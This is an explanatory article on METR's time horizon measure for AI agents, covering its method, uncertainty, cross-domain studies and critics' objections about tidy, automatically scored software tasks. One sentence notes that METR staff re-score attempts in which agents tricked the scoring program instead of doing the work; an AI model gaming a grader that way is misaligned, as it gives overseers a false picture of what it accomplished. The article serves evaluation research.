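# How METR has answered criticism of its time horizon measure for AI agents

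## What does METR's time horizon measure?

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and what risks they pose. Its most widely shared result is a chart of the time horizons of AI agents. An AI agent is a language model joined to software, known as a scaffold, that lets the model run commands, look at the results and choose its next step. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed with a stated probability, which is 50 percent unless METR gives another figure. Task length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. For example, if an agent has a time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

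METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the method in a revised version of that paper, which they retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and extended to newer models.

### Why human time

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems on which a model gets a percentage score. Kwa and colleagues saw several faults in this approach. Many benchmark problems are artificial. Some benchmark builders keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which skews any comparison with people. Benchmarks also saturate quickly, meaning the best models soon solve so many of the problems that the benchmark can no longer measure them well.

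A percentage score also depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored 100 percent, 58 percent and 4 percent on the paper's three task sets. David Rein, a co-author, said in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that people who wanted to compare the models of 2017 with those of 2025 previously had to judge by feel how much harder the newer benchmarks were. He said the team wanted a single scale that would work for the whole period.

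METR uses the time a task takes a person as a rough stand-in for the number of steps in the task. The number of steps matters because, according to METR, agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. METR gave this explanation in its announcement of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, to account for why models that beat experts on many exams could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Human time also predicted results well. In the paper's data, its logarithm accounted for about four fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate. The paper credits Richard Ngo with an earlier version of the idea. In 2023 he proposed describing an AI system by how much time human experts could have for a task and still do worse than the system.

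Time captures only one kind of difficulty. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Rein that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as someone else multiplies two two-digit numbers by hand. Measured in minutes, the two problems are equally difficult, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein did not dispute this. Many benchmarks already test for rare expertise, and METR wanted to factor expertise out and get closer to measuring something like agency, though Rein called that an open area and did not want to claim too much.

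### The tasks

The original task suite, the fixed collection on which METR tests agents, had 170 tasks from three sets.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of the tasks, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These take a skilled person between one minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the agent must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and has to work out the conversion rules from example files.

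Seven of the tasks are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), each of which METR rates at eight hours. In one, the agent gets a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, are in scrambled order, and it has to recover as much of the model's original performance as it can.

The other 66 tasks are the software atomic actions (SWAA), single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking from four file names the one most likely to contain a password. METR wrote this set for the paper because the oldest models could do nothing longer. GPT-3 scored zero on everything in HCAST and RE-Bench, and METR assigned a zero there to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, because it could not take in enough text to work with the scaffold. On SWAA, GPT-2 succeeded 40 percent of the time, GPT-3 65 percent and GPT-3.5 95 percent.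 Later models get nearly all of it right, so the set is useful only for measuring early models. Few tasks fall between the longest SWAA tasks and the bulk of HCAST, which begins at about four minutes, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well they can measure horizons in that range.

In all three sets, a program checks the result, and METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers do not train models on them. Rein gave AXRP several reasons why the tasks are mostly about software. The dangers that most concern METR depend on skills in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers also put much of their effort into these fields, and code is easier to check automatically than fiction, for example. Rein granted that a measure based on the fields developers focus on may overstate what AI can do in others.

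### From test runs to a number

METR first times skilled professionals doing the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Each timed human attempt is called a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful baseline times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For example, if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. Where METR has no usable human time, it uses an estimate.

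Each agent then attempts each task several times from a fresh start, about eight times in the paper and six in METR's later measurements. Every attempt counts as either a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the problem. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and re-score them.

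Before fitting anything, METR reduces the weight of tasks that resemble one another. HCAST's 97 tasks fall into 46 families; in one, the agent builds crossword puzzles of various sizes. An agent that can build one crossword can probably build the next, so counting every puzzle in full would give crosswords too much weight. METR therefore weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

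METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the record of each agent separately:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes a given task, t is the length of that task, and h is the agent's time horizon, in the same unit as t. The slope, b, is a positive number that sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The natural logarithm is ln, and exp is its inverse, the exponential function. METR takes t from the baselines and finds the h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is one half whatever the slope, so h is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate.

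The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal (h/t) raised to the power b. If the slope b is 1, halving a task's length doubles the odds of success.

METR gave GPT-5, the OpenAI model of August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. With an illustrative slope of 0.87, its 80 percent horizon would be about 28 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, in line with the paper's finding that the 80 percent horizon is four to six times shorter. A 30-minute task is shorter than the 137-minute horizon by a factor of about 4.6. Raising that factor to the power 0.87 gives odds of success of roughly 3.7 to 1, or a success rate of about 79 percent. An eight-hour task is 3.5 times as long as the horizon, and the same calculation gives a success rate of about 25 percent. Success declines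 gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent with a two-hour horizon still fails at a fair number of half-hour tasks and completes some that take a person a full working day.

The curve comes from item response theory, a family of methods that psychologists use to estimate a person's ability from right and wrong answers. Those methods usually estimate the difficulty of each question from the same answers, so one candidate's score can depend on how the others did. METR bases difficulty on the human times instead, so a new model's results don't change the older models' horizons, and ability is measured in minutes rather than as an abstract score. This approach assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the AI anywhere on the scale. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and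 30 minutes.

The "50 percent" in a time horizon is an average over tasks of a given length, and an agent's success rate can vary widely among those tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current results, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 attempts the same two-hour task ten times, it is therefore quite likely to succeed every time or not at all. Because tasks of nearly equal length ended up at opposite extremes, the time a task takes a human must leave out a good deal of what makes it hard for an AI.

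### How exact the figure is

METR publishes a 95 percent confidence interval with each time horizon. To compute it, METR makes thousands of data sets (10,000 in the paper) by randomly drawing task families from its own data, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. A draw may include the same task twice and leave another out. METR calculates a time horizon for each data set, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. It shows how far the estimate might have moved if METR had used other tasks of the same kind. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes its intervals in much this way, as being about what an entirely new set of tasks would give.

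The range can be very wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She does not take the 12 hours literally and attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks and a nearly saturated task suite.

Comparisons between models are less uncertain than the wide intervals around each model's time horizon, because the errors are largely shared. If METR's two-hour tasks happen to be harder for AI than most two-hour tasks, every model's measured horizon will be too low. One model can therefore be clearly better than another even when their intervals overlap a great deal. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust the trend across models more than any single model's time horizon.

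The interval leaves out some sources of error. The resampling treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty and found that the intervals widened by 14 percent, which is small next to a range like the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about METR's method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Finally, resampling only reuses the tasks METR has, so it cannot show how agents would do on kinds of work missing from the suite.

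### Two common misreadings

MIT Technology Review found that people often misread the original chart because its measures are complicated, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR addresses two basic mistakes on its results page.

The hours in a time horizon are human hours, and they measure how hard a task is. They can be mistaken for the length of time an AI can work on its own, but an agent that runs all night has not shown that it has an eight-hour time horizon. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look things up less and often write a program in one go where a person would use trial and error. METR does not publish an exact running time for the agents, which varies with the company hosting the model and the set-up.

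The other mistake is to add short tasks together. Someone who solves 1,000 mathematics problems at an hour each has worked for 1,000 hours, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could divide up the problems and solve them without communicating. METR uses "task" to mean a coherent piece of work that can't be divided so easily. Its example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A model can therefore complete a huge number of short jobs and still have a short time horizon.

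### The result of March 2025

To find the trend, METR plots the time horizons of models that were at the frontier when their developers announced them against the announcement dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same height, and a straight line means that the horizon grows by a constant factor over equal periods. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which is the calendar time the best measured time horizon takes to double.

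The points lay close to a straight line. In the original paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at about an hour, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's announcement added that the models of the time almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person less than four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours. In the revised version by Kwa and colleagues, time horizons range from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which is between eleven and twelve doublings in a little over six years. The estimated doubling time is 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. o3 lies above the line, and the paper does not settle whether progress had sped up since 2024.

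METR has published three versions of the measurement. The original, TH1, came out in March 2025 with 170 tasks, and TH1.1 followed in January 2026 with 228. The third, TH2, is a suite of longer tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on in November 2026. Critics have objected that the tasks are nearly all software, that they are tidier than real work, and that the figures for how long the tasks take people are unreliable. They have also objected that a 50% success rate is too low a standard, that the fitted curve is questionable, that too few of the tasks are long enough for the newest models, and that nobody should project the doubling time into the future.

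## Does the trend hold outside METR's software tasks?

METR's first task suite is nearly all software work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that none of the tasks needs a mouse or requires the agent to cooperate or compete with anyone. Critics object that AI could be improving quickly at tasks like these and still be improving slowly, or be far behind, at most other work.

The research group Epoch AI made the objection most clearly in a 2025 essay, *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can). Epoch AI argued that if AI could do most tasks that take a person an hour, it should already have taken over much ordinary work. Yet people still write emails, most of which take much less than an hour. Epoch AI put some of this down to people underusing the tools, but thought the main reason was that a time horizon applies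 only to the kind of task it was measured on.

The essay's best example is chess. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a chess test would have given the programs of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or even days. He used a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time, but the point would hold even if the conversion were far off, because those programs could only play chess. Epoch AI also gave an example in the other direction, from OSWorld, a benchmark of simple jobs on a desktop computer. People succeeded at about 73 percent of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI system of the time, which had an hour-long horizon in software, managed a little over 40 percent.

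Epoch AI had two further reasons: many jobs need a success rate far above 50 percent, and real tasks are hard to separate from their context. An AI that writes good emails may still be unable to answer one about a job opening, because it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job or when they are free to talk. Epoch AI accepted, though, that METR had found exponential improvement on the kinds of tasks in software benchmarks, and it thought the doubling time mattered more than the current horizon.

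### A second software benchmark

The original paper included a partial test of whether the trend depended on METR's choice of tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from large open-source programs such as Django, filtered so that a program can check the solutions. Kwa and colleagues took the published results of six models, fitted the same kind of curve and again found that the time horizon grew exponentially. But the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite.

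METR attributes the difference to the estimates of how long the SWE-bench tasks take humans. Contractors had sorted the tasks into four bands by how long an engineer would need after a few hours of getting to know the code. METR converted each band to a single time, using 3.9 minutes for fixes of under 15 minutes. It then had human baseliners attempt four tasks from that band without that preparation. The tasks took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour band took about as long as their label implied.

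Weak models succeed mostly at the easiest tasks, so when the times assigned to those tasks are too short, weak models' horizons are lowered the most. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's later o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. Over the same period, then, the horizon doubled between two and three times on METR's tasks and almost six times on SWE-bench Verified.

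Four timed tasks are weak evidence for this explanation, but the explanation fits the pattern of the errors. The check makes it less likely that METR found exponential growth only because of the tasks it chose. It doesn't address Epoch AI's criticism, because SWE-bench also consists of software tasks.

### The July 2025 study

METR's fuller reply is *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025. METR did no new experiments for it except one small run on a video benchmark. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. The benchmarks cover science questions (GPQA Diamond), contest mathematics, competitive programming (LiveCodeBench), computer use (OSWorld, and WebArena for work on websites), questions about videos, and self-driving cars.

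METR's curve has two unknowns for each agent, the time horizon and the slope. Where a benchmark had results for each task, or separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR fitted both values to them. Often the only public result was one overall percentage, which cannot determine two unknowns. In those cases METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6 per doubling of task length (0.87 in the earlier formula, which uses natural logarithms). This means each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR then searched for the time horizon at which the curve's predicted score matched the model's actual score.

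The estimated time horizon can depend heavily on the assumed slope. Suppose every task takes a person two minutes, and an agent gets a quarter of them right. Assuming a slope of 0.6 gives the agent a time horizon of about 34 seconds, but if the true slope is 0.3, the horizon is less than 10 seconds. METR warned that the shortcut can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the typical length of the tasks. On METR's own suite, the shortcut's estimates were always within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25 percent. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, where the real slope is much steeper than 0.6, and it greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

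METR also corrected for guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 25 percent chance of being right, so the curve levels off at 25 percent instead of zero. For the AIME, a mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, METR set the chance at one in a thousand. On some benchmarks, METR lengthened the human times to allow for people who fail. For example, people had solved 72 percent of OSWorld's tasks, so METR divided the times by 0.72.

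Under the last rule, METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28 percent, and METR thought a time horizon would mean little if the relationship were any weaker.

Many of the human times were rough estimates. For the MATH benchmark, Thomas Kwa, one of METR's researchers, timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, METR estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken during practice for job interviews. METR asked readers to treat any single benchmark's result as noisy and to look at the results together.

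### What METR found in 2025

AI systems had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics and coding, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that had doubled about every four months since 2024. This suggests that software is not unusual among the subjects that AI developers care about most.

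Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, at a minute or two, but were growing at a similar rate. METR put the lag at roughly two years. The OSWorld figure was especially uncertain because METR had to assume the slope.

Self-driving showed the slowest growth. METR took the average driver-reported distance that Teslas covered before the driver had to take over, and converted it into driving time. The resulting horizon doubled about every 20 months, or about 0.6 times a year. METR thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the figures METR needed. The slow rate may therefore reflect Tesla's progress more than that of self-driving as a whole.

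METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This is evidence against the suspicion that the exponential trend is peculiar to software, but exponential growth can happen at very different speeds. A horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold in five years, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold. So nobody can use METR's software trend to predict when AI will manage a day's work in another field, even if progress there is also exponential.

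### Where length did not predict success

On some benchmarks, longer tasks were not much harder for AI. Video-MME consists of questions about videos of different lengths. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50 percent only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or more than 16 hours. METR did not conclude that the model could do 16 hours of work.

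One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR tested this by running GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, a result consistent with no effect. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question does not grow with the length of the video. People can also skip through a long video, so its length is a poor substitute for the time they take to answer. That time may still predict success on video questions, but METR could not find the timings to test this.

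SWE-Lancer is harder to explain away because it tests software work, using about 1,400 real freelance programming jobs worth more than a million dollars in total. o1's success rate had no significant relationship with a job's price, although better-paid jobs would be expected to take longer and AI to fail at them more often. This surprised METR, and Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, still did not know the reason. Price may be a worse measure of working time than it seems. For benchmarks like this one, METR recommends reporting a percentage, or the share of the money that a model earns, instead of a time horizon.

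For GPQA Diamond, METR had experts' own estimates of how long the questions took them. Longer questions seemed much harder for the older GPT-4 Turbo, but length hardly mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got most questions right. The sample was small, and errors in the answer key may partly explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that the link between human time and difficulty can weaken as models improve, even within one benchmark.

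All this rules out a single time horizon for all work, and METR does not defend the idea. METR says on its results page that a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. It expects horizons across economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Kwa gave an example from the bottom of the range, saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Models of that period had horizons of hours on METR's software tasks.

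### Computer use since 2025

In July 2025, METR did not know whether the domains with short horizons would catch up or stall. AI has since caught up on the original OSWorld tasks. Epoch AI's forecast of scores above 85 percent by the end of 2025 proved a little early. But by June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with about 73 percent for people on the original.

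Those tasks take people about two minutes, however. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced them with 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old web portal, match receipts in an inbox to bank charges, find employee details in an earlier report, and respond to an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks, though it scored 54.8 percent with partial credit.

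Success also fell as tasks got longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10 percent of those between 137 and 163 minutes, or any that were longer. Since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were well below 50 percent even on the shortest tasks, their horizons on this benchmark must be under 45 minutes. On METR's suite, the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate is very uncertain, and a pass in OSWorld 2.0 requires getting the entire workflow right, but the gap between software and computer use had clearly not closed by the middle of 2026.

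The gap has narrowed since. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new score is much higher than the best result from June, with or without partial credit.

The reasons for failure also seem to have changed. In 2025, METR wondered whether clumsy tools caused the failures, since OSWorld's creators had found inaccurate mouse clicks in three quarters of those they examined. By June 2026, XLANG Lab found that the leading agents could handle the interface but lost track of constraints, missed new information and guessed when they should have asked the user. Some models still had trouble clicking. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate steps and found click errors among the common faults. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7 percent on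 this test and 83.4 percent on OSWorld.

### From benchmarks to jobs

Nearly all of METR's evidence in the July 2025 study came from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same field. Benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar ones. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI progress in general look faster than it is. The study also largely left out the skills needed in management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

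A small test at Epoch AI supports the first of these doubts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of benchmark results.

METR's newest measurements do not extend to other occupations either. The November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues covers abilities that matter for AI research, including some work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a reason for caution about extending a trend from coding to work that is harder to check, though the objection that tidy, automatically scored tasks overstate AI's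 abilities is a separate one.

The broadest evidence on other occupations comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had GPT-4 search O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, for tasks on which a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. They tested 6,648 of these tasks, using one or two concrete examples of each. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without editing.

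Averaged over all the models, 60 percent of the answers were usable as they stood, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. The best models of spring 2024 succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70 percent. Success rates did not differ enormously between types of job, ranging from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. The rate was 56 percent in management and 65 percent in the group that includes nurses.

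These figures cover only the written part of each job, so a good answer to a nurse's written task doesn't show that a model could do the rest of a nurse's job. Each model got all the information it needed in the prompt and had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files, using software or dealing with other people.

Mertens and colleagues found that task length mattered much less than in METR's data. When a task took ten times as long, the predicted success rate fell by only 6.6 percentage points. On the scale they use, their slope is 0.27, compared with 1.08 for METR's data, or 0.99 without the shortest tasks. They call METR's pattern a crashing wave, because AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a given length. They call their own pattern a rising tide, because newer models improve by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

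It is not settled why the two differ. Mertens and colleagues think the most important reason may be that METR's tasks are more deterministic, with clearer right answers. Their own computer and mathematical tasks have a slope of just 0.29, so the field of work can't be the whole explanation. The form of their test, a short written answer that a person rates, is therefore a likely cause.

Errors in the human times could also flatten the curve, since the raters reported task lengths and nobody timed the tasks. To explain the full difference, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. METR did find a larger error in the easiest SWE-bench tasks, though only for four of them, and that error may have come entirely from assuming that the engineer already knew the code.

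The flat curve puts the 50 percent and 80 percent time horizons oddly far apart. For the models of spring 2024, predicted success is 50 percent on tasks of tens of hours, but reaches 80 percent only on tasks of less than five minutes. On METR's suite, two leading models from that spring, GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 50 percent horizons of 9 and 18 minutes.

The doubling time is just as sensitive to how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's long-run figure of seven months. But success in their data depends so little on length that a slight general improvement is enough to double that task length. With a curve as steep as METR's, the same improvement would give a doubling time about four times longer, or most of a year. Mertens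 and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

Their study supports METR's claim that AI is improving quickly outside software, at least on written tasks, but it gives much less support to measuring that improvement with a time horizon. The slope is about 0.08 per doubling when converted to the scale of METR's July 2025 study, a third of the minimum METR required to include a benchmark in its main analysis.

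## Do tidy, automatically scored tasks overstate what AI can do at work?

Most paid work, even in software, is less tidy than METR's tasks. Each task in the first suite comes with full instructions and everything the agent needs, and a program scores the result as a success or failure. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin calls such tasks contrived. He argues that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. METR did not comment before Transformer published the essay.

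Witkin takes this part of his case from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring restricts the form of a solution and leaves little room for judgment about what is worth doing. No task involves other agents whose moves the AI would have to anticipate. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource. Few tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because such tasks would have made the human baselines more expensive to collect. A task's environment changes little unless the agent changes it.

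The tasks also need less context than work within a larger project. An engineer who has maintained a program for years can guess the cause of a new bug from earlier ones, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Such knowledge helps little with METR's tasks. Among other critics, the newsletter Understanding AI similarly describes the tasks as well-defined, self-contained and easily verified, and the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* adds that none of them requires a new idea.

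Automatic scoring matters more because developers also use it to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. METR's *Research Update* (2025) accepts that this could make AI better at work that a program can check than at work that it can't. The time horizon would then be too long as a guide to ordinary work. It might also grow too fast, because more training of this kind could widen the gap.

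METR's choice of tasks could have a similar effect. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) explains that it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. METR's suite includes only part of HCAST, and Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task families in that part. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that memorised a solution in training could succeed without having the skill the task is meant to measure. But Witkin does not compare success rates on the public and private families, which would be the natural way to check for this.

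### The messiness test

Kwa and colleagues tested whether messiness makes a difference within their own suite. They checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features that are more common in hard real-world work, including the five above and whether the situation is new. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has, and the average was about 3.2 out of 16.

Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, and transcripts of their attempts suggest why. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function when every probe counted against it, so it could not check guesses freely. In another task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use an interface, but agents typically guessed first and opened the file only after an error. Half of the 32 failed o1 attempts that METR examined ended too early,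 with an answer that was nonsensical or unchecked.

Kwa and colleagues then split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. Performance improved at a similar rate in both, with no sign of levelling off in the messier half. But no model succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

The 30 percent success rate is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how long the tasks are. It also isn't comparable with the newest models' success rate of about half on the whole suite, which includes the easy SWAA tasks that the messiness test leaves out. The 30 percent also describes models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Still, Witkin has a point about presentation, because a reader who sees only the main chart can't tell that messier tasks of the same length are harder for AI.

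METR's reply depends on AI improving at a similar rate on messy and clean work. If messiness only shortens the horizon by a constant factor, it modestly delays when AI reaches a given level. For example, if horizons on messy work were ten times shorter but also doubled every seven months, they would reach any given length about two years after horizons on clean work did. A longer doubling time would matter far more. Starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a horizon of one working month was 4.8 years away. Halving the starting horizon added only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time added 4.8 years.

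METR's test compared tidy tasks with somewhat less tidy ones, so it can't rule out slower growth on very messy work. The average messiness score across all the tasks was 3.2 out of 16, so the messier half would average only 6.4 even if every task in the cleaner half scored zero.

Some of the 16 features are the same in every task. A program scores all the tasks, and none involves another agent, so comparing the two halves can't show how these two features affect the trend. Critics object most to the automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the range of tasks that AI would need to master to automate a software engineer's job.

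### Code that passes the tests

To find out what automatic scoring misses, METR has had people judge similar work as a whole, which it calls holistic scoring. It first tried this in the original paper, using five recent issues (requests to fix or add something) from its own code. It split one in two to make six tasks. The models could not have seen the solutions in training.

The employees who maintained the code graded each solution as they would a colleague's work. A solution got 1 if they would accept it as it stood, 0.75 if it had trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if someone would have to redo it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each tried every task at least five times. On three of the six tasks, no model ever scored above zero. On a fourth, the models together scored almost nothing, although the task was to write simple comments in ten files and a maintainer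 had done it in five minutes. o1 did well on the other two, averaging 0.88 and 0.85.

People who were new to the code also struggled. METR graded four solutions by outside contractors and found two acceptable as they stood, one acceptable with trivial flaws, and one not yet acceptable. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models' results were roughly what METR's curves would predict from the contractors' times, so their failures don't contradict METR's time horizons if the comparison is with a skilled newcomer, though six tasks are very few. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, whereas the models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the code.

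The experiment also shows why METR relies on programs to score solutions. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, and their grades agreed closely with one another, with correlations of about 0.9. Contractors took 8 minutes and agreed less, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.6. Good holistic scoring therefore requires a grader who knows the project. Even at 3.5 minutes each, grading one model's six attempts at all 228 tasks of TH1.1 would take about 80 hours, and long tasks would surely take longer to grade.

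*Benchmarking Real Work*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, is meant to reduce that cost. An engineer would save a copy of the code and write a rough specification before starting a real piece of work. Afterwards, an AI would turn these into a test task with conditions for an AI judge to apply. Having just done the work, the engineer could check the judge's decisions or grade an agent's solution much faster than someone new to it.

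METR's August 2025 study compared the two kinds of scoring directly, using 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece of text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. Its instructions gave the function's name and inputs and linked to related code. METR read all 18 issues and judged that none depended on private knowledge.

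Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the issues in a basic scaffold. METR scored the work automatically by running the original human author's tests, which the agent had not seen. The agent passed all of an issue's tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

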